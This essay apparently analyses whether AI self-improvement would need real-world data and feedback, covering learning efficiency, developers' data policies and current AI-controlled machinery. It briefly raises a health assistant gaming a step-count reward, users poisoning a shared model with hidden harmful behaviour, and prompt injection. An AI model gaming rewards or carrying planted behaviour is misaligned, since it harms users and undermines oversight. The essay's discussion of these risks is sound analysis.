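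AI might also fall behind human researchers on techniques it invents, even if it matches them on older ones. Today's models understand the transformer, the network design behind most language models, largely because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that AI had just invented would have none of that material. AI could write tutorials for its successors, but Davidson notes that models often learn less well from AI-written training data than from human writing.

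He argues that both problems would slow each step without preventing acceleration. Forethought's newsletter edition of the essay gives an example in which AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then one month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make every step 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second a month and a half, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

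The example assumes that each step is delayed by the same proportion. If the first step took 50% longer and the second took six times as long, both would last six months and the acceleration would disappear. Davidson gives a reason to expect proportionally equal delays: every new technique, whether the first or the fifth, arrives without a body of human writing about it. But techniques could become harder to understand and test as they move further from anything people have studied, so the argument makes continued acceleration plausible but not certain.

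A reader of the newsletter raised a different problem. To stay productive as a field changes, researchers need to develop good judgement about new ideas from only a few examples. If AI can't do that, it may never reach the explosion that is supposed to make it a better learner. Patel (2025) makes the same objection more bluntly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finding it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Davidson answers that AI could compensate with speed, knowledge and huge numbers of copies, using constant checking to get through the parts it does badly. That might be enough for parity, but it is much less clear whether it would be enough to invent a new way of learning.

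Two other limits could slow progress even if data didn't. Some algorithmic improvements work better with more computing power, but a software explosion by definition holds computing power roughly fixed. Davidson says this could very plausibly block the explosion, although he classes it as a computing problem. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that if AI does 95% of a process, the remaining 5% can limit the speed of the whole. If that 5% takes as long as before, the process can't become more than 20 times faster, however quickly AI does the rest.

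### Would an algorithm from a data centre learn physical work?

If the explosion happens anyway, AI would be superhuman at AI research but would know little about most jobs. Davidson thinks it could learn them quickly. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience. A learner as efficient as a person would need only a small part of that, so the main delay would come from persuading companies to share their data. For skills specific to one role, an AI system might have to shadow the person doing it, which would take longer.

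The estimate depends on distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a learning algorithm developed at Google DeepMind, mastered both games by training separately on each. Engineers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, audio and robot control. Davidson adds that human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, yet people now use it to understand string theory. He therefore expects an efficient learning algorithm developed on virtual tasks to work on real ones too, even if the networks trained on those virtual tasks would not.

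These examples support only part of what Davidson needs. AlphaZero learned each game by playing an enormous number of games against itself, inside a computer that reproduced the rules perfectly. Transformers also need a great deal of data in each new field. Both cases show that an algorithm can work in a new domain, but not that it can learn there from as little practice as a person. People can learn in new domains from little practice, but their way of learning evolved in the physical world and later proved useful for abstract problems, whereas Davidson needs an algorithm from the virtual world to work in the physical one.

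David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, give a reason for caution in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the work on AlphaZero. He and Sutton write that agents of its generation mastered many simulated tasks but never progressed to open-ended real-world problems, where the goal is often hard to define. They expect newer agents to do so by learning from real experience.

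Davidson's best reply is that evolution didn't select for an algorithm that could do string theory, while AI companies would be trying to produce one that could do physical work. They could develop an algorithm on mathematics and coding, test how quickly it learned World of Warcraft or an obscure government computer system, and keep the versions that learned fastest. They could then check the best ones on a few real-world tasks. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could compare learning algorithms without a diverse set of real problems. But comparing algorithms takes much less data than learning every job. If one algorithm learned to fold laundry in 20 hours and another needed 2,000, a short trial on a few robots would reveal the difference. So even on Davidson's account, the companies would need some feedback from the real world, and the disagreement is about how much.

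Current algorithms learn from data far less efficiently than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is at least 50,000 times as many. He also points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, which suggests that learning limits robots more than hardware does.

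Making models larger wouldn't close the gap. In the standard formula for how language models improve with scale, the prediction error is roughly

*error = floor + parameter term + data term*

The parameter term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the data term shrinks as the model trains on more text. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be larger for the same total error. Using the constants from the best-known study of this relationship, Patel calculates that such a model would need about a tenth as much data. That tenfold reduction is far smaller than the gap of 50,000 times or more, so human-level efficiency would require a different kind of learning.

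The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that anyone has found a way for AI to improve rapidly without real-world feedback. Patel explains that reinforcement learning still needs many human examples because a model learns from its successful attempts. It must succeed occasionally before training can help much, and expert examples in each field get it to that point. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts severely limits the supply of these environments, and that trying to go much faster would produce "slop". Reed said in May that he had seen no compelling evidence that this training generalises broadly, and Davidson's assessment in September was only a little more favourable.

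The training data companies buy is weaker evidence of their expectations about AI progress than it might seem. Patel argues that companies wouldn't train models on consultants' slides and spreadsheets if they expected a human-like learner soon. But he also recognises that it's efficient to teach a common skill once and spread the cost over billions of uses. A company could believe that a better algorithm was two years away and still want to sell a good spreadsheet assistant this year.

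Progress on continual learning, the ability to keep improving through use, would be more direct evidence. Today's models adapt within a session but lose most of what they learned when it ends, unless they leave notes for the next one. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written advice to the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees that the problem is serious, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more optimistic. In August 2026, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still described the ability as something to come. He had earlier given even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, for any office job.

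There is one report of AI improving the learning process itself. According to One Percent Rule's *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, Silver has said that a reinforcement-learning algorithm discovered by a machine outperformed those designed by people. The report is second-hand, and beating other algorithms doesn't show that this one could learn unfamiliar physical work in a few hours. But the report makes it less speculative that automated researchers could find better learning algorithms.

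The plan to film people has a further problem for physical work, because a recording shows what a person did but not what would happen if a robot tried it. In the fleet experiments, robots needed practice on real objects as well as imitation to become reliable. A much better learner would need less practice, but nobody has shown that it would need none. A thousand people with cameras could record enough in four months to give robots a good start, but someone would then have to let the robots act and let a developer train on the results.

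It therefore seems reasonable to expect that AI researchers could make large advances in learning without first deploying AI throughout the economy, but much less certain that the resulting system would learn physical jobs at human speed. Transformer describes the two camps as disagreeing mostly about timing. One thinks AI could begin to transform the world within months of automating its own improvement, and the other thinks it might take five years, 20 or longer.

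### Learning from everyone's experience

A model that learns no faster than a person can still improve quickly if enough copies of it are working. A thousand copies working for one month accumulate about 83 years of experience. This is why Patel thinks a model able to learn on the job might become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithm.

Silver and Sutton go further and predict that experience will eventually become a far larger source of improvement than human data. They want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, to act through sensors and machines as well as text, and to plan by predicting the results of their actions. They also want grounded rewards, which are scores based on what happened instead of a person's opinion of the plan. For example, an AI language tutor could be rewarded for its student's exam results, because an expert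 who scores the lesson in advance might reject an unfamiliar method that works.

In one thought experiment, an AI system is trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago. It might explain physical events in terms of spirits, and further reasoning over the same texts would not necessarily correct that mistake. The system would have to form hypotheses and test them against the world.

But their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that learned inside a computer. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This supports the data-centre view as much as theirs, at least in fields where software can check the answer, unlike cooking, nursing or plumbing.

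Grounded rewards are also subject to Goodhart's law. A health assistant rewarded for a user's step count might nag an injured person to walk. Silver and Sutton propose a separate network that combines several signals to suit the user's goal and adjusts the mix when the user is dissatisfied. This would help when users can recognise a bad result, but some harms appear years later or fall on other people.

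Patel expects diminishing returns from pooling the experience of many copies of a model. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, but the millionth might see almost nothing the others had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if improvement followed a power law, in which each equal gain requires multiplying the number of copies at work.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an AI bookkeeper's failures fall with experience according to

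*failure rate = k × experience^(−0.3)*

where *k* is a constant and experience is the total number of tasks that all its copies have completed. Halving the failure rate then takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times as much experience. If the bookkeeper fails on 8% of tasks after its first million, and its copies continue to complete a million tasks a month, it improves as follows.

| Total tasks completed | Failure rate | Further time needed at a million tasks a month |
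|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8% | – |
| 10 million | 4% | 9 months |
| 100 million | 2% | 7½ years |
| 1 billion | 1% | 75 years |

To halve its failures every year, the company would need usage to grow tenfold every year. Usage of a popular new product can grow that fast for a while, but the amount of bookkeeping in the world limits how long this can continue.

A better algorithm could help in two ways. If it needed only a tenth as much experience to reach any given level, the failure rate would halve once, but the next halving would still take ten times as much experience. If it changed the exponent from −0.3 to −1, each halving would take only twice as much. The second improvement would make a broadly deployed explosion far more likely. The phone-packing robots improved steeply as their fleet grew, but only on one narrow task.

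Deployment also helps developers in ways that the formula leaves out. Technologik points out that customer revenue helps pay for the computing power for training, and that real use reveals a model's strengths and weaknesses. Models might also change the economy a great deal before they can learn on the job. The blogger Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks that even models stuck near their 2025 level would do so, because people would gradually reorganise work around what the models can do.

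In December 2025, Patel expected no runaway advantage for the first company to make progress on continual learning, partly because rivals would soon copy it. But by August 2026, he was predicting that the leader's advantage would grow faster once deployment became part of training, since the best model would attract the most demanding work and learn the most from it. Both predictions could be true at different stages. A company whose model is learning thousands of unfamiliar jobs could benefit from each new kind of customer, but extra customers won't help the leader much if the thousandth consultant already adds little to what the model learns.

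If models learned mainly from use, companies would have a reason to release powerful models sooner. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it publicly until June. A similar delay would mean missing four months of experience that competitors' models could be gaining. Learning from use would also complicate safety testing, because a model that changed every day could differ from the version evaluators had approved.

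Combining what separate copies of a model learn raises further problems. Patel thinks merging thousands of updated copies into a single model may be technically harder than updating one customer's copy. A malicious user could try to teach the shared model a hidden harmful behaviour. A company can also pool experience only from customers who agree to let it train on their work.

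## Will companies and governments supply the data and feedback?

Suppose a maintenance engineer asks an AI assistant why a pump keeps overheating. The assistant suggests a worn bearing, the engineer replaces it, and the conversation ends. The AI's developer may have a record of the advice, but it doesn't know whether the pump ran normally afterwards. That information might be in the factory's maintenance log, in a sensor reading that nobody saved, or only in the engineer's memory.

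Developers see very many attempts at real work through their products, but far fewer outcomes. For example, when an AI advises a factory on how to fix a pump, the developer can use that advice as training feedback only if someone matches it to the pump's later condition and the factory lets the developer train on both.

Programming comes closest to an exception. According to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* (2026), GitHub trains its coding assistant, Copilot, on data that includes the suggestions programmers accept or modify. An accepted suggestion provides favourable feedback within seconds, but it doesn't show whether the code caused a fault a month later.

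### Scattered records and missing outcomes

Many industrial companies have never gathered their records in one place. In a chip factory, each machine may store its own data, and the team running one machine may be unable to see the readings from another. Other companies keep laboratory notes and quality reports on paper or as unsearchable scans. They may track a few measurements closely and delete the rest.

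A former employee of Palantir, a company that helps large organisations connect their data, argued in 2024 that the difficulty of getting data from such organisations would make AI's effect on the economy gradual. Selling a large company a multimillion-dollar software package could be easier than getting the data needed to make it work. One company expected would-be suppliers to spend more than $1 million on a secure room before it signed anything. Departments had contradictory security rules, and some staff feared that the software would replace them or make their work look bad. Palantir responded by sending at least a third of its workforce to customers' sites to set up the software, train people and negotiate for access to data.

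Once the data arrives, someone has to clean it. Two columns in a factory's log might be identical because one is a copy, or because two different sensors happened to give the same readings that day. A data scientist who mistakes the second case for the first may delete a working sensor's readings.

AI agents have probably made much of the data cleaning easier since then. In 2024, the same writer found it quicker to reformat files with ordinary scripts than to keep correcting a chatbot. The coding agents in the robot experiments by Xiao and colleagues could read logs, write programs that interpreted camera images, and fix training code without human direction. Such agents should be able to transcribe scanned forms, reconcile two departments' part numbers and connect an old machine to a database. For everyday use, they may not even need a central dataset, because they can look up each form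 as needed, as a new employee would.

Training is more demanding, since it requires many attempts matched to their outcomes. An agent can't recover a reading that nobody saved, and it can't settle the question of the two sensors from the log alone. Someone has to look at the machine or find its wiring diagram. The agent also needs permission to see the data. A bank may require a named person to approve access for each project, and that person might reasonably be more cautious about software that can copy everything in an afternoon. If negotiating access takes six months and cleaning the data takes another six, an agent that cleans instantly only halves the delay.

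So the argument from 2024 still holds for access and for missing outcomes, but it is much weaker for the routine technical work.

### What the main developers' terms allow

The large AI developers have very different data policies for individuals and organisations. The table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and the companies' separate terms for businesses.

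| Developer | Personal accounts | Business customers | How long it keeps personal chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | No training unless the organisation opts in | Ordinary chats stay in the user's history; temporary ones last 30 days |
| Anthropic | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the user's setting allows it | No training unless the customer joins a partner programme, sends feedback or opts in | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
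| Google | Trains on chats while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | No training without the customer's permission | 18 months by default, up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read the chat, 72 hours if the setting is off |

Each company makes exceptions to these periods. Anthropic, for example, can keep chats for up to two years if its safety systems flag them.

Most consumers supply training data without deliberately choosing to. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Grok all use consumer chats for training unless people opt out. Meta gives users in the United States no way to opt out, although people in Britain and the EU can object. Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats until August 2025, when it changed its terms and asked existing users to accept or decline.

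Data is hard to withdraw completely. Engadget warns that old chats remain available for training after a user opts out. Anthropic, by contrast, promises not to use earlier chats in future training, but it doesn't remove them from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress.

Even when people agree to share their data, the developer may not see the outcome. Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive from its training data, unless the user copies it into the chat. This sensibly protects privacy, but if Claude helps to plan a budget, the connected spreadsheet may be the only record of whether the plan worked.

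Business customers have to opt in before AI companies train on their data. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists coding sessions from the company's Development Partner Program as a source of training data. OpenAI lets organisations share data from one project or all of them. Google doesn't use even the feedback that business users send to train the models behind its Workspace products. In April 2026, GitHub began training on individual Copilot users' interactions unless they opted out, but according to ITPro, GitHub exempted its business plans.

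Smaller software suppliers may ask for broader rights to use their customers' data. According to PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026), standard clauses in business software contracts give AI vendors sweeping rights to train on material such as customer data, source code and financial records. Some companies may therefore have agreed to this without noticing.

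### Why a promise not to train may not be enough

A developer can store data without training on it, but businesses worry about storage too. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that data from its most capable models be kept for 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety and that it expected the rule to be unpopular. The safety argument for retention is that an attacker can spread a plan over several conversations. Aleah Houze of OpenAI gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one chat and about remote access in another.

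Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, citing The Information, reports that a large US utility had planned to test whether Anthropic's Fable model could run its core power infrastructure. The utility cancelled the test because Anthropic wouldn't permanently guarantee that it would retain no data. The dispute over data was enough to prevent the trial, so it is unknown whether Fable could have done the job.

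Other companies limit the data that AI developers can collect or train on. The drug company Novo Nordisk still uses Claude for some tasks but bans employees from giving it proprietary data. Northrop Grumman, an aerospace company, runs open-source models on servers with no outside connection. The telecoms company C Spire has contracts that forbid OpenAI and Anthropic from training on its data, but Tom's Hardware reports that C Spire still worries about the technical usage data they collect.

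Anthropic has since offered a compromise. Pragya explains in *Anthropic data retention policy changed* that business customers will be able to run automated safety checks on their own systems without giving Anthropic access to the underlying data. This should make companies more willing to use the models for sensitive work. But Anthropic learns nothing from that work, so AI could spread widely through industry without producing much training feedback.

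### Paying experts and building practice tasks

Developers who can't learn from customers can pay people to produce data. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue estimates that developers spend roughly $7 billion a year on outside data suppliers, not counting their own efforts. Transformer also reports that they spend billions a year on data, compared with tens of billions on computing power. DePue writes that one supplier, Mercor, has a few million experts under contract and is rumoured to have $2 billion in revenue.

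The best-known example is Project Mercury, in which OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Plenty of finished spreadsheets already exist, but as Forethought explains, they don't show the process of building a model. A step-by-step demonstration might include the assumptions the banker tried and the errors they corrected. These demonstrations are examples of what experts consider good practice, and they don't show whether an investment based on the model made money.

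A practice environment can supply feedback on far more attempts. Once engineers have built the simulated task and its verifier, a model can try the task thousands of times for little more than the cost of computing power. Mechanize builds some of its environments from existing software. If the task is to recreate a program, the verifier can compare each attempt with the original, so nobody has to mark it.

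Many other tasks have no ready-made answer. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hijacks a model by hiding instructions in material such as a web page. The company needs people who are very good at breaking into systems to design realistic attacks, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are a limited number of them to hire. Higher pay might attract them from other work, but it can't quickly increase their number. Many other fields have the same shortage.

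### Recording people and operating robots

Recording ordinary work looks easier to scale up. Davidson's plan to record 1,000 people in each job for four months would take about 700 working hours per person. At an illustrative $50 an hour, recording one job would cost $35 million and recording a thousand jobs would cost $35 billion. That is five times what developers now spend on outside data, but large AI companies could probably afford it over several years. It would cost less if people recorded work their employers were already paying them to do.

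The recordings would be harder to use than to make. McIntyre considers raw recordings of experts too unstructured for current training methods. Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering an AI system's questions. He told Transformer that even then, the developer would need months of data to begin, and the first attempt would fail. Cameras also don't record some things that matter in physical work, such as how tightly someone grips a tool.

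Recording also needs the consent of several groups. An employer might agree while its staff refuse, especially if they think they are training their replacements. A nurse's camera would film patients, and an accountant's screen would show clients' finances. AI companies can avoid some of these objections by recording their own operations first. GitHub's chief product officer said the company had improved its models with interaction data from Microsoft, its parent company, before turning to customers.

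The most direct way to demonstrate a task to a robot is to operate it by remote control. The robot records each command along with what its cameras and joints sensed, and someone can check the result. This captures more of what a robot needs than a video of human hands, but it is slow. If an operator made one attempt every four minutes, the phone-packing fleet's pace, and succeeded 75% of the time, as people did in that study, they would produce about 11 successful examples an hour.

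A developer can buy robots, phones and boxes without asking a manufacturer for access, so it can produce as many demonstrations as it is willing to pay for and then let the robots practise. But a workbench won't reproduce some conditions in a busy factory, such as a late delivery or a worn conveyor belt.

### Would companies sell their data?

Private data helps protect many companies from competitors. If a developer trains a general model on a manufacturer's process records, the manufacturer's rivals can buy access to what the model learned. Forethought observes that the most successful sales pitch to businesses today is a promise never to train on their data.

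Davidson thinks this resistance will weaken as AI improves, for two reasons. First, data could become worth far more to an AI company than to its owner, because a system trained on it could work across the whole economy. The AI company could then offer more than the owner's expected future profits, perhaps in shares. Second, and more convincingly to Davidson, the AI company could agree to train a version of its model on the owner's data and use it only for that owner. The owner would get a better tool without helping its competitors, though the model would learn more slowly than one trained on data from many companies.

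Either deal could fail. A chief executive may want to keep running an independent business or hold out for a higher price. Customers may not trust the developer to keep the data separate. Davidson replies that in a competitive industry, once one company has adopted AI, the others will struggle to resist adopting it too.

A company's bargaining power depends heavily on whether someone else can supply the same data. If ten freight companies have similar dispatch records, a developer may need to buy from only one or two. Those that don't sell will still face competition from the resulting AI system, so each has a reason to sell early, and the price should fall. A chipmaker whose process no one else has mastered can ask for much more, but it also has more to lose by selling. Common office data may therefore be fairly cheap, while the rarest industrial data stays private.

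A reader of DePue's essay expects the owners of scarce data to gain leverage and insist that AI companies keep nothing. The reader says that many publishers who sold training rights to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it because they value the data more highly. The reader would prefer a model that learns on the job inside the customer's own systems and sends nothing back. That would suit customers, but it would prevent the developer from pooling what thousands of copies learned, and Patel's broadly deployed intelligence explosion depends on that pooling.

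### Should developers collect data on a much larger scale?

DePue argues that AI companies should treat data as seriously as computing power. He estimates that the public internet contains only about 300 trillion tokens of useful human text and thinks developers are close to exhausting it. Much of the remaining knowledge is in private records or people's heads. He believes current training methods could automate most economically valuable work with the right data, so he concludes that the speed of data collection will limit the speed of automation.

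He proposes to begin with a census of what data exists and what is missing. Developers would predict what a model in 2030 will still do badly and start collecting data on those tasks now. They would license or buy datasets, and sometimes buy whole companies. They would also persuade important businesses to stop deleting records, even before anyone had agreed to buy the data.

DePue expects developers' spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. Spending would have to almost double every year from $7 billion in 2026, which is possible if data keeps making models more valuable. He argues that a later dataset can be worth more than earlier ones if it takes a system from 99% of a job to all of it, because the employer no longer needs a person for the last 1%. But his forecast assumes that AI will keep needing large amounts of data. If researchers find a learning method as efficient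 as a person's, developers will need far fewer examples of each task, although they will still need facts that nobody has recorded.

DePue suggests that developers run companies at a loss to obtain their data. An owner can install sensors from the start, link every action to its result and train on all the data without having to negotiate with a customer. For example, a developer that owned a warehouse could learn which packing method led to the most returns.

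Customers already worry that their AI supplier will become a competitor. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to its Claude models while Windsurf, a coding-assistant company, was discussing a sale to OpenAI. Anthropic was also expanding its own coding product, Claude Code. If AI developers entered many more industries, other businesses might become even less willing to share data with them.

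This route is also easier in some industries than in others. A developer with enough money could open an accounting firm within months. Building a chip factory or an electricity grid would require years, licences and far more capital, and buying an existing one could require government approval.

### Governments as suppliers

Governments can make data available that companies would not pool on their own. DePue suggests legislation covering research funded by public grants. He also argues that the United States should treat data as a strategic asset, because China's government has more control over its economy and might be able to organise data collection nationally.

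Ukraine's effort to share battlefield data for training AI shows why a government may be a useful supplier. An army owns both its drones and their recordings, so a single institution can consent to their use. The outcome is often visible within minutes, since a drone either reaches its target or doesn't. But the record would have gaps, because a drone that loses its signal may send back no evidence of what went wrong. Some of the data would also become outdated, since tactics may stop working within months as the enemy adapts. The data would be valuable for teaching systems to navigate and recognise vehicles, but not for unrelated work such as running a water plant.

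Governments also have reasons to keep data about publicly owned facilities secret. If a government shares its power stations' operating records with an AI developer, attackers have more places to steal them from.

### Which feedback can developers get?

Feedback on conversation and code is already plentiful, because hundreds of millions of people use AI products and the default terms usually let companies train on the data. Most of this feedback is people's immediate reactions, which are a poor guide to results that take months to appear.

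Developers can buy expert demonstrations, practice environments and robot time. Supply should grow with spending, but more slowly in fields where few people have the necessary skill. Robots are easier to add than experts, so physical skills that robots can practise at a workbench may improve faster than skills that depend on years of professional judgement.

AI developers mostly need consent from the institutions that run factories, hospitals, power grids and armies to get data on how those operations turn out. A developer can simulate a grid or hire retired engineers to describe one, but only the operator has the full record of what happened to its equipment in the last storm. Many private companies may eventually share such records to keep up with competitors. A utility with no local rival will face less pressure to share, and it can also adopt an AI system under a contract that forbids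 the developer to learn from the system's use.

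## What machinery do AI systems control today?

Machine-learning systems already run some pumps, cooling systems and robots without a person approving each command. Most are built to control one process. General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-5 can now operate some robots and laboratory equipment, but the best-documented cases are tests.

| Machinery | Kind of AI | Authority | Do outcomes return to training? |
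|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional factory arm | Little or none | Acts alone, following a script | No |
| Humanoids in shops and factories | Learned robot policies | Varies from acting alone to remote control by a person | At some companies |
| Data-centre cooling at Google | Narrow controller | Acts alone within limits | Yes |
| Distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant | Narrow controller | Acts alone within limits | It learned in simulation |
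| Magnets of a fusion experiment | Narrow controller | Acts alone for seconds at a time | It learned in simulation |
| Power grids | Mostly forecasting models | Mostly advises | Operators can compare forecasts with what happened |
| Attack drones | Narrow navigation and image recognition | A person usually picks the target | Recordings can improve later versions |
| Robot dog in Anthropic's tests | General-purpose model | Acts under approval | No retraining reported |
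| Protein laboratory in Boston | General-purpose model | Acts alone within automatic checks | The model sees the results, but no retraining reported |

### Industrial robots and humanoids

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body. They installed more than 600,000 that year. The global average is now 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, while South Korea has 1,066. China's factories have around 2 million robots, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

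These totals don't measure AI, because the Federation counts any reprogrammable, automatically controlled arm that can move in at least three axes, whether or not it uses AI. Damon Binder explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that such arms have been stronger and more precise than a human arm for over half a century. But because they couldn't see or think, engineers had to program every motion in advance. A welding arm of this kind can work all night without supervision, but it doesn't learn from its bad welds.

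Businesses also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. A robot carrying goods past people has to sense where it is going, so it usually needs more perception than a welding arm in a cage.

Humanoids get more attention but are much rarer. The Federation's first count found about 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). To qualify, a robot must look like a person and operate autonomously in places designed for people, though it doesn't need legs. The count leaves out consumer and military models.

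Chinese manufacturers shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about 80% of the world total, according to Xinhua figures in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies about 18,000 shipments worldwide, more than twice the Federation's number. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since a small humanoid sold to a hobbyist counts as a shipment but not as a professional sale.

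Humanoid robot shipments grew quickly in 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimated that 19,100 shipped in the first half of the year, more than triple the number in the same period of 2025 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Counterpoint Research estimated more than 22,000 for the same half-year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026) and more than 38,000 for the first nine months (ITHome, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026).

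### How many humanoids do paid work?

The number of humanoids doing paid work must be much smaller than the number shipped, though nobody seems to have published a reliable count. Susanne Bieller, the Federation's general secretary, said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Research institutions bought some, and companies bought others to generate data for improving AI models. Carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

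In 2026, most of the growth came from robots that greet, guide or serve the public. For example, AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, according to ITHome's report of Counterpoint's data. Unitree, the second-largest manufacturer, still sells mainly to researchers, teachers, software developers and entertainers. Counterpoint describes deployments in factories and warehouses as proofs of concept and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

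Smart Analytics Global seems more optimistic, reporting that over 70% of humanoid shipments in early 2026 went to "industrial and commercial applications". Both firms could be right, because commercial applications include guiding visitors around a theme park, which is poor evidence that humanoids can assemble cars.

Revenue doesn't show how much work robots do either. Unitree, which listed its shares in Shanghai in August, reported revenue of 1.8 billion yuan (about $255 million) for the first nine months of 2026, up 56%, according to Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026). Its profit excluding one-off items fell by 19%. A university that buys a robot to study walking adds as much revenue as a warehouse that uses one all day. AgiBot has proposed a unit of useful output, the "Worken", to measure what its robots do after delivery, according to City News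 Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share, Outpaces Rivals* (2026). Regular figures on useful output would be more informative than shipments if someone outside the company checked them.

There are some convincing examples of robots doing useful work. Kommersant's *IFR* (2026) describes a robot that fits connectors on a production line at the Chinese battery maker CATL. It has replaced manual labour for that operation and works with over 99% accuracy, though on a line fitting 1,000 connectors per shift, someone could still have to fix up to ten. The American company Figure AI reported that several of its robots had sorted parcels for about 200 hours without operators intervening. In China, a pharmacy project run by the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan has gone from a pilot to daily operation.

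A person may be controlling a humanoid that appears to act alone. At a competition in Hangzhou in October 2026, for example, a student remotely controlled a Unitree robot to grasp an object. The shipment figures don't separate hours of autonomous work from remote operation. Robots bought to generate training data may spend much of their time under human control, because the person's movements are the data. Some of the robots that contribute most to training may therefore be doing no paid work.

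Galbot is an exception, because it uses data from real transactions in its shops to keep improving its control system. A shop with a large, changing stock and long opening hours can reveal faults that a laboratory test would miss.

### Plants, data centres and grids

Narrow AI systems have directly controlled fixed equipment for several years. In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. Following the recommendations took staff a lot of effort, so by 2018 Google had let a newer version control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the software took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within its safety limits. A local control system checked each command before carrying it out, and staff could take over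 at any time. Google and DeepMind reported that energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over several months as the system collected more data, so the results of its actions did feed back into its training.

In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that a controller trained by reinforcement learning had run a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days. It learned the task in a simulator, then adjusted the column's valves by itself. JSR adopted it for regular use the following year. One column is a small part of a chemical plant, and conventional automation still ran the rest.

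Some equipment runs too fast for a person to approve each action. DeepMind and a Swiss research centre in Lausanne developed the fusion controller that Janjua and colleagues list among those trained only in simulation. In experiments lasting a few seconds, it adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils thousands of times per second to hold a hot plasma in shape.

Power grid operators use machine learning mostly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. People and conventional software then decide which power stations should run. Batteries are a partial exception, because Tesla's Autobidder software decides when large batteries should charge or discharge as electricity prices change, and sends them the commands. The American utility that planned to test Anthropic's Fable on its core power infrastructure would have gone much further, but it cancelled the test over data retention.

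In these cases the controller has a small set of possible commands, a measurable goal and an older control system to fall back on. It is therefore much easier to trust than a general-purpose model with access to a whole plant. For the same reasons, success with one column or cooling system is weak evidence that AI could run the plant.

### Military drones

An "autonomous" drone can mean several things, because software may handle some functions while a person handles others. On nearly all drones, software keeps the aircraft level by adjusting the motors many times per second. Many can also fly a planned route. When an enemy jams satellite navigation, some can find their way by comparing camera images with a stored map.

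AI plays a more consequential role in guiding drones during the last part of an attack. The pilot picks a target on the video feed, and image-recognition software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. But once the radio link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

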